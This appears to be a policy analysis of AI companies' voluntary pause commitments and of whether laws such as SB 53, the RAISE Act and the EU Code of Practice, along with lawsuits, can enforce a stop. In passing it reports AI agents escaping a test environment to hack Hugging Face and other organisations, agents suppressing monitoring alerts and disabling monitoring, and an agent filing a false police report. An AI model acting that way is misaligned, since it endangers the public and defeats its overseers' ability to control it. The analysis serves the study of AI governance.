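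Neither scenario seems to apply. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence of a secure lead. OpenAI had described rigorous safety cases as something it was still working towards, so Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that all its competitors could already make them.

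The pause on general releases has no clear basis in the policy either. Anthropic promises not to weaken its protections against weapons misuse, but in November it was asking for stronger ones. The policy also does not contain a 14-day wait. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its steps over time, which implies they are not yet formal commitments.

All three steps were therefore discretionary, as far as the published policy shows. The closest it comes to a requirement is a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing outside the two scenarios. Anthropic paused even though it had not promised to do so in these circumstances. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn a broader promise because it doubted that pausing alone would help.

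The pause shows that Anthropic can stop for six weeks without knowing that its rivals will do the same, so it could have promised at least that much in February. This does not quite contradict its earlier argument, which was mainly about long pauses. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

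### How much time Anthropic's steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low.

The group uses a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research and progress speeds up. Forecasters run the model with and without a measure and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities. Because the inputs are uncertain, each comparison produces a wide range of possible delays. A median of 2 to 3 days means about half of the simulated delays are shorter and half are longer.

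A 42-day delay sets a company back so little in the model largely because research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods between November and January, so the next run should start from a better design than it would have had in November. If 95% of a company's progress during those weeks comes from work that continues and only 5% depends on starting the run, the delay would set the company back by about 2 days.

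The estimate for the 14-day wait is larger. If Anthropic keeps the wait throughout takeoff, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay can exceed two weeks because the wait applies again to each new model. Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment, not to keep the wait throughout takeoff.

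Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their result agrees fairly well with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, since both would be wrong if the group's model used a wrong estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

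Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day offer badly inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if no other research could go on during them. Few people who think alignment needs years of further work would find that enough.

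These estimates measure how long the delay postpones the danger, which was not Anthropic's main stated aim. Suppose thieves would have had a 10% chance of stealing the next model's weights under November's security and have a 4% chance under January's. The risk of theft then falls by more than half, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is therefore a strong objection to presenting the delay as a slowdown of AI, but it is little evidence of whether the model will be safer when Anthropic trains it. That depends on what the transferred staff achieve.

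### The cease clause applied to the same facts

NIST's clause fits the Hugging Face break-in better than OpenAI's own framework does. The clause covers development as well as deployment, and harm was already occurring because agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI should have stopped that test and any similar work, whatever level it had assigned to the models, unless it considered the harm not severe. OpenAI did much of what the clause recommends when it cut off the riskier research uses and restored them one at a time.

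Astra is a less clear case because NIST's clause depends on residual risk. If the new controls made escape and misuse unlikely enough, OpenAI could continue the work that met them and hold back the rest, as it did. The clause would have allowed this partial halt more readily than OpenAI's own instruction for Critical models. It would also have required OpenAI to compare the remaining risk with a stated tolerance, which OpenAI has not published.

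Google's decision on Argon also fits the clause. A model's risk can be acceptable with vetted users but not with the general public, so an organisation may stop one kind of deployment and allow another. But NIST would also ask about the risk from training and internal use, which Google's framework mostly leaves to security controls.

It is harder to tell whether the clause called for Anthropic's pause. If the company thought that training the next model under November's security posed an unacceptable risk, it should have stopped until the security improved, as it did. But Anthropic said it was holding itself to a higher standard, and did not call the risk unacceptable. It could have said the same if it had considered the risk acceptable and only wanted a wider safety margin.

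The clause also applies to frontier AI development as a whole. RogerDearnaley wrote that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15–25%. Under NIST's third example, a company whose leader believes this would have a strong reason to stop building frontier models altogether, because few people would call such a risk tolerable. Amodei replies that developers can make the risk very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is also a promise to stop when Anthropic judges the risk unacceptable.

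### Whether written commitments caused the pauses

A pause at a company with a written policy doesn't show that the policy caused it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's framework influences its decisions. A pause after a summer like that one might be 90% likely if the framework has influence, and still 60% likely if it doesn't, because the break-in alone gave OpenAI good reasons to stop. Seeing the pause should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 60%.

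OpenAI's two-week pause began after the break-in and covered models it intended to deploy, whether or not they had reached a threshold, so it resembles a response to an incident. The additional limits on Astra came within a day of a finding under OpenAI's framework and applied specifically to that model. The framework probably influenced those limits, at least by making the company look for the ability and giving it a recognised reason to act.

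Anthropic's case shows that a company can pause without a clause that requires it. Written commitments may still have contributed, because Anthropic had spent three years with a policy that made pausing a normal subject of discussion, and had hired people who took the idea seriously. Nobody can know whether it would have paused in November 2026 without that history. Google's case is the least informative, since its framework called for a review and the restriction could have resulted from that review, the company's general caution, or concern about its reputation.

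The same events also put pressure on all three companies. That summer's incidents had worried researchers and the public. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), Parekh wrote that the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. Those actions would have given every developer a reason to act before officials did. Parekh also reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Because the three companies made their decisions under the same pressure, those decisions are weaker evidence about the policies than three independent ones would be.

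The cases also leave out decisions not to pause. If a company found a dangerous ability, decided that the threshold didn't apply and continued, the public might never hear of it. A study of announced pauses alone would then make commitments look more effective than they are.

No company in the three cases publicly said that it wanted to continue but its policy prevented it. A case like that would be much better evidence, especially if the company had suffered no incident, its rivals were still going ahead, and the stop lasted until the company met a condition written down beforehand. Internal records could also help by showing whether executives had planned to proceed before someone pointed to the policy.

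## Whether anyone can enforce a stop

A company that continues when its policy calls for a stop could face four kinds of enforcement. If the law imposes a duty to stop, a court or regulator can penalise the company for continuing, whatever it has promised. If the law instead requires a company to follow its own published policy, the company is bound only by what it wrote. Liability can make a company pay or change its conduct after harm has occurred. Breaking its word can also damage a company's reputation and turn customers, staff, investors and politicians against it.

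None of the four documents by itself creates a legal duty to stop. NIST's framework is voluntary, and Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary too. But laws in California, New York and the European Union attach consequences to some of what the companies publish, and a few other US states reward firms for following NIST's framework.

| Text | Legal duty to stop | Legal duty to follow the text | Liability after harm | Reputation |
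|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, cease clause | No | No | Following NIST can help a firm's defence in some states | Weak, since outsiders rarely see a firm's risk tolerance |
| OpenAI, version 2 | No | Only as far as its legal compliance document adopts it | Yes, under general law | Stronger for releases than for training |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | No | Yes, if Google uses it as its California framework | Yes, under general law | Stronger for releases than for training |
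| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | Only as far as its legal compliance document adopts it | Yes, under general law | Stronger for releases than for training |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 calculations, and it exempts models below that threshold even if they are dangerous. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

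A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and how it reviews safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer does not have to promise to stop. It could write that its chief executive will consider the evidence and decide, and it would comply if the chief executive did so. If it instead writes that it will halt training at a certain threshold, the law requires it to halt.

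Enforcement therefore depends largely on which document a company designates as its California framework. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so California may be unable to enforce a pause commitment that appears only in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, but a court would have to decide whether that makes all of the Preparedness Framework binding.

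SB 53 also prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements, in any setting, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. If Anthropic said it was delaying a model under its scaling policy while secretly training it, the statement could break the law even though the policy is voluntary. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which probably protects an honest mistake about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

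Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. In the earlier example of a large training run, leaving the chips idle for two weeks cost about $67 million. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine than pause for two weeks, even if it were certain to be caught.

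SB 53 sets a lower threshold for casualties than OpenAI, whose definition of severe harm starts at thousands. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

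Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known loss of control by an AI developer, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold.

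California came closer to imposing a duty to stop with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut it down completely. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom told agencies to draft new safety rules that revive the shutdown idea. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which set out the state's next steps on 18 November, mentions mandatory safety standards and oversight. A shutdown requirement would give a company the means to stop a model, but somebody would still need the power to make the company do so.

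OpenAI has also changed its position on SB 53. It had opposed the law, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A constitutional challenge could weaken the law before California strengthens it. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI argues in a lawsuit that a different California statute, which requires summaries of training data, violates the company's right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country. If courts struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow it would have little effect.

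### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This legal duty applied regardless of what the developer had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended act drops that ban and closely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, make no false statements about it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services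 will oversee it.

Both states considered requiring developers to hold back dangerous models, but settled for requiring them to keep their own promises. Legislators could write the weaker requirement without agreeing on how much risk is too much.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

EU law comes closest to requiring a company to stop. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. A company that leaves the code must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

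Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory defines in advance when it will accept a systemic risk. It must justify these criteria, base them on measurable tiers, usually of model capability, and include a safety margin. It may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds. These can include withholding the model, restricting access, or withdrawing a model already on the market. The signatory then reassesses the risks.

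Like NIST's cease clause, this rule covers development as well as release and depends on whether the risk is acceptable. It also shares the clause's main weakness, which is that the company sets the limit. But NIST never sees an organisation's risk tolerance. A signatory must send its unredacted framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so an official can ask why a limit is so high.

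The Commission has been able to enforce the act against model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the European market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Even a 5% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $75 million, more than the $67 million cost of leaving chips idle.

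The Commission's power is strongest over release. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its American offices might argue that the Commission had no authority over it. The code covers a model's whole life, but the fines are imposed under the act. As of early December 2026, no order to withdraw an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model has been confirmed.

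A government can also act faster by other means. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market, which did more to stop a model than anything in SB 53 would have.

### State laws that refer to NIST

Laws that reward firms for following NIST's framework can also give the cease clause some legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans building or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting violence or unlawfully discriminating. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar recognised framework.

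A Texas prosecutor could argue that a company did not substantially comply if it lacked the halt plan that the profile suggests, or had a plan and ignored it. But the suggestions are optional, so the company could reply that it had never adopted that suggestion. Texas law also doesn't specify how many suggestions a company must follow to substantially comply.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more relevant to the bank whose lending model discriminates, because it covered discrimination in important decisions such as those about loans, jobs and housing. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation, for example through testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. The bank could hardly claim to have followed the framework if it kept using a model that it knew was causing families to lose their homes.

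Colorado postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI sued to block the act on constitutional grounds (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). It is unconfirmed whether Colorado's NIST defence is now in force.

A defence of this kind rewards stopping but doesn't require it. A company can ignore NIST and risk going to court without the defence, which it needs only if it has broken some other rule. Neither state's law was written for pandemics or runaway AI research, so the defence adds least where the cease clause covers catastrophic risks.

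### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made one promise to stop that is broader than anything in their current policies. They were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately mitigated them. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

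That promise covers development and has no exception for competitors. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and the commitments provide for no inspector, court or fine. The text also has no procedure for a company that later drops the matching promise from its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

So far, public criticism has been the only penalty for breaking the pledge. In 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking it. They could embarrass the company, but they could not make it withdraw the model.

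### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can do more once a company has caused harm. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two older areas of law that apply to every business.

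One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

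The complaint's title page cites no claim under SB 53, and its introduction mentions neither the Preparedness Framework nor NIST. It does accuse OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the Preparedness Framework, the case could become the first test of whether such a document can be used against the company that wrote it. It is unconfirmed whether the state relies on the framework elsewhere in the case.

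Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. The break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI's framework had not called for a halt, so a suit based only on broken promises to stop might have had no grounds.

The possible penalties depend on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The article also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation. If a million people were misled, the maximum would be $5 billion, though a judge could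 award far less.

The court orders that California wants matter more for enforcing a stop. They would make OpenAI end the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance and give up any profits from them. An order not to test certain models without specified safeguards would create a legal duty to stop, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. But the state sued four months after the break-in, and a trial could take years. A temporary order would come sooner if a judge agreed that the danger was urgent.

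OpenAI disputes the case. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. Those improvements could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary. But Boone also reported Bonta's point that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

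Private groups are trying the same route against five companies at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups also cite other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to Philadelphia's police. They can ask a court for an order but not for civil penalties. Under California law they must also show that they themselves lost money or property, which is hard to do when the danger is a future catastrophe.

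### Complaints and reviews inside the companies

Regulators and courts usually need someone inside a company to tell them that it ignored a trigger. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the options must include a board member.

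Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, protect the people who make them, and update its board on them every quarter. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could find that Anthropic had failed to send a Risk Report to its board. They would not assess whether the report was right that a model was safe to release, so a company can pass such a review every year while making bad decisions.

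OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its Preparedness Framework through an internal complaints policy, and promises to investigate them. In October 2025, when it restructured as a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation, it made an agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement lets the foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorney general monitors this arrangement, but the committee is not required to use its power.

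The committee's independence is in doubt. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding such a director.

Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of its compliance, but no such review is confirmed at OpenAI or Google. SB 53 does require all three companies to offer an anonymous complaints channel to staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Each company must send monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a complaint accuses.

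Those employees can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. If it punishes an employee who shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

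Contractors have no such protection, because legislators removed them from the bill. An engineer who merely noticed that a paused run had restarted might not count as responsible for managing risk, though a more general California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation. A Californian employment law may also be of limited help to Google DeepMind's staff in London, who have complained about limits on what they can say.

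### When a developer ignores its trigger

Suppose a large developer promises in its California framework that if a model reaches a certain level of cyber capability, it will halt training until stronger security is ready. On 1 March its tests show that a model has reached that level. The security isn't ready, but the developer continues training.

The developer has now broken SB 53, and the good-faith exception doesn't protect it because the exception applies only to statements. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. Announcing that it is following its framework would be a second violation. SB 53 leaves open whether each further day of training counts as another.

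The attorney general can act only after learning of a breach. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The developer writes these summaries itself, and they are confidential. A member of its safety staff is more likely to reveal a breach than the summaries are.

A fine also wouldn't stop the training. To stop it, the attorney general could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid a practice that breaks another statute. The judge would then be enforcing the developer's own trigger. But a training run may last only a few months, so it could end before the judge ruled.

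The result changes if the developer has written that it will halt when it "determines" that a model has reached the level. Anthropic uses this wording for its automated-research threshold. Executives who look at the same tests and decline to decide that the model has reached the level may not have broken the promise. The attorney general would have to show that they acted dishonestly or unreasonably, which is much harder than comparing a test score with a number.

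If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework doesn't apply, and the attorney general would have to show that the company misled people. In Europe, the Commission could act no matter which document contained the promise, as long as the model was on the market or about to reach it.

NIST's clause has no penalty of its own. A firm that ignored it might lose a defence in Texas, and an injured customer's lawyer could cite the clause as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A written risk tolerance that the firm had exceeded would help that lawyer, so firms have a reason not to write one.

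### When a developer deletes its trigger first

Suppose the developer expects its model to reach the threshold in March and removes the promise in February. Under SB 53, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It needs nobody's approval, and the law doesn't say what would make a justification inadequate. If the model reaches the threshold in March, the developer won't be breaking a promise, so its safety staff will have no violation to report. They could still report a danger they believe is specific and substantial.

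If the developer waited until 10 March to delete the promise, it would still have broken its framework for nine days, and the deletion shouldn't undo that. But it could have trained the model throughout those nine days, and it would barely notice even the maximum fine.

Williams and Freund had thought that breaking Anthropic's general promise to pause would bring significant public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention. Anthropic instead withdrew the promise openly, publishing its reasons and the new text. The withdrawal drew public scrutiny, and some people lost trust in the company, but no regulator is known to have penalised it.

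Consumer law doesn't make these commitments enforceable either, because a company that makes a promise sincerely and later withdraws it openly hasn't usually lied. Customers or staff would have a stronger case if they could show that the company was already planning to drop the promise while using it to attract them.

A company would find it harder to escape European law by editing its own framework. If a signatory deleted its limit, it would have to send the new framework to the AI Office and justify the change, and the act would still require it to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission could reject the justification and ask the company to restrict the model. Under NIST's clause, a company would have no limit to delete and could raise its risk tolerance instead.

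California could make deletion less useful by amending SB 53 to require 60 days' notice before a developer weakens a trigger, while letting developers strengthen one immediately. In the example, the old promise would still be in force when the model reached the threshold. A developer would sometimes have to keep a badly designed trigger for two more months, but that is a minor drawback if the trigger concerns mass casualties.

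### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will halt training" risks a penalty that its rival avoids by writing "we will consider appropriate measures". The law then treats the more careful company worse. The risk of private lawsuits strengthens the incentive to promise less, because lawyers can quote a firm promise in court.

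The companies' behaviour partly fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for their legal duties, which may keep SB 53's penalties from applying to their more ambitious statements. Anthropic says the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it also withdrew its general promise to pause.

Still, the order of events is evidence against the penalties being the main cause. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a looser standard in October 2024, Google dropped its rule on pausing in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause on less careful rivals that April. All three changes came months before Newsom signed SB 53. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the promise in 2026, and legal penalties are not among them. Anthropic says it keeps legal duties in separate documents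 so that its policy stays focused on the most important risks.

Companies may not say publicly that they fear lawsuits, so the size of the penalty is better evidence than their stated reasons. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum under SB 53, the expected cost would be $100,000, too little to explain rewriting a policy that affects billions of dollars of computing. Legal fees and the embarrassment of a trial would do more harm, and the threat will grow if California raises the penalties or wins its suit against OpenAI. The objection therefore applies better to future laws than to what the companies have already done.

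Researchers could test whether penalties lead companies to weaken their promises once the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. They could compare the number of strict promises in companies' legally required frameworks with the number in their voluntary policies, and check whether developers too small for the Act's strictest duties make stricter promises. If promises kept getting weaker in the required frameworks but not in the voluntary policies, that would be good evidence that penalties were responsible.

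Enforcing only the promises companies volunteer rewards developers for staying vague. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by requiring some promises. SB 53 already requires large developers to include thresholds, but it lets them describe those thresholds as loosely as they like. A law could require each framework to name at least one test result at which the developer would stop training, and let a regulator reject a meaningless one. Public nuisance law also avoids the problem, because a company can be liable for endangering the public whether or not it promised anything.
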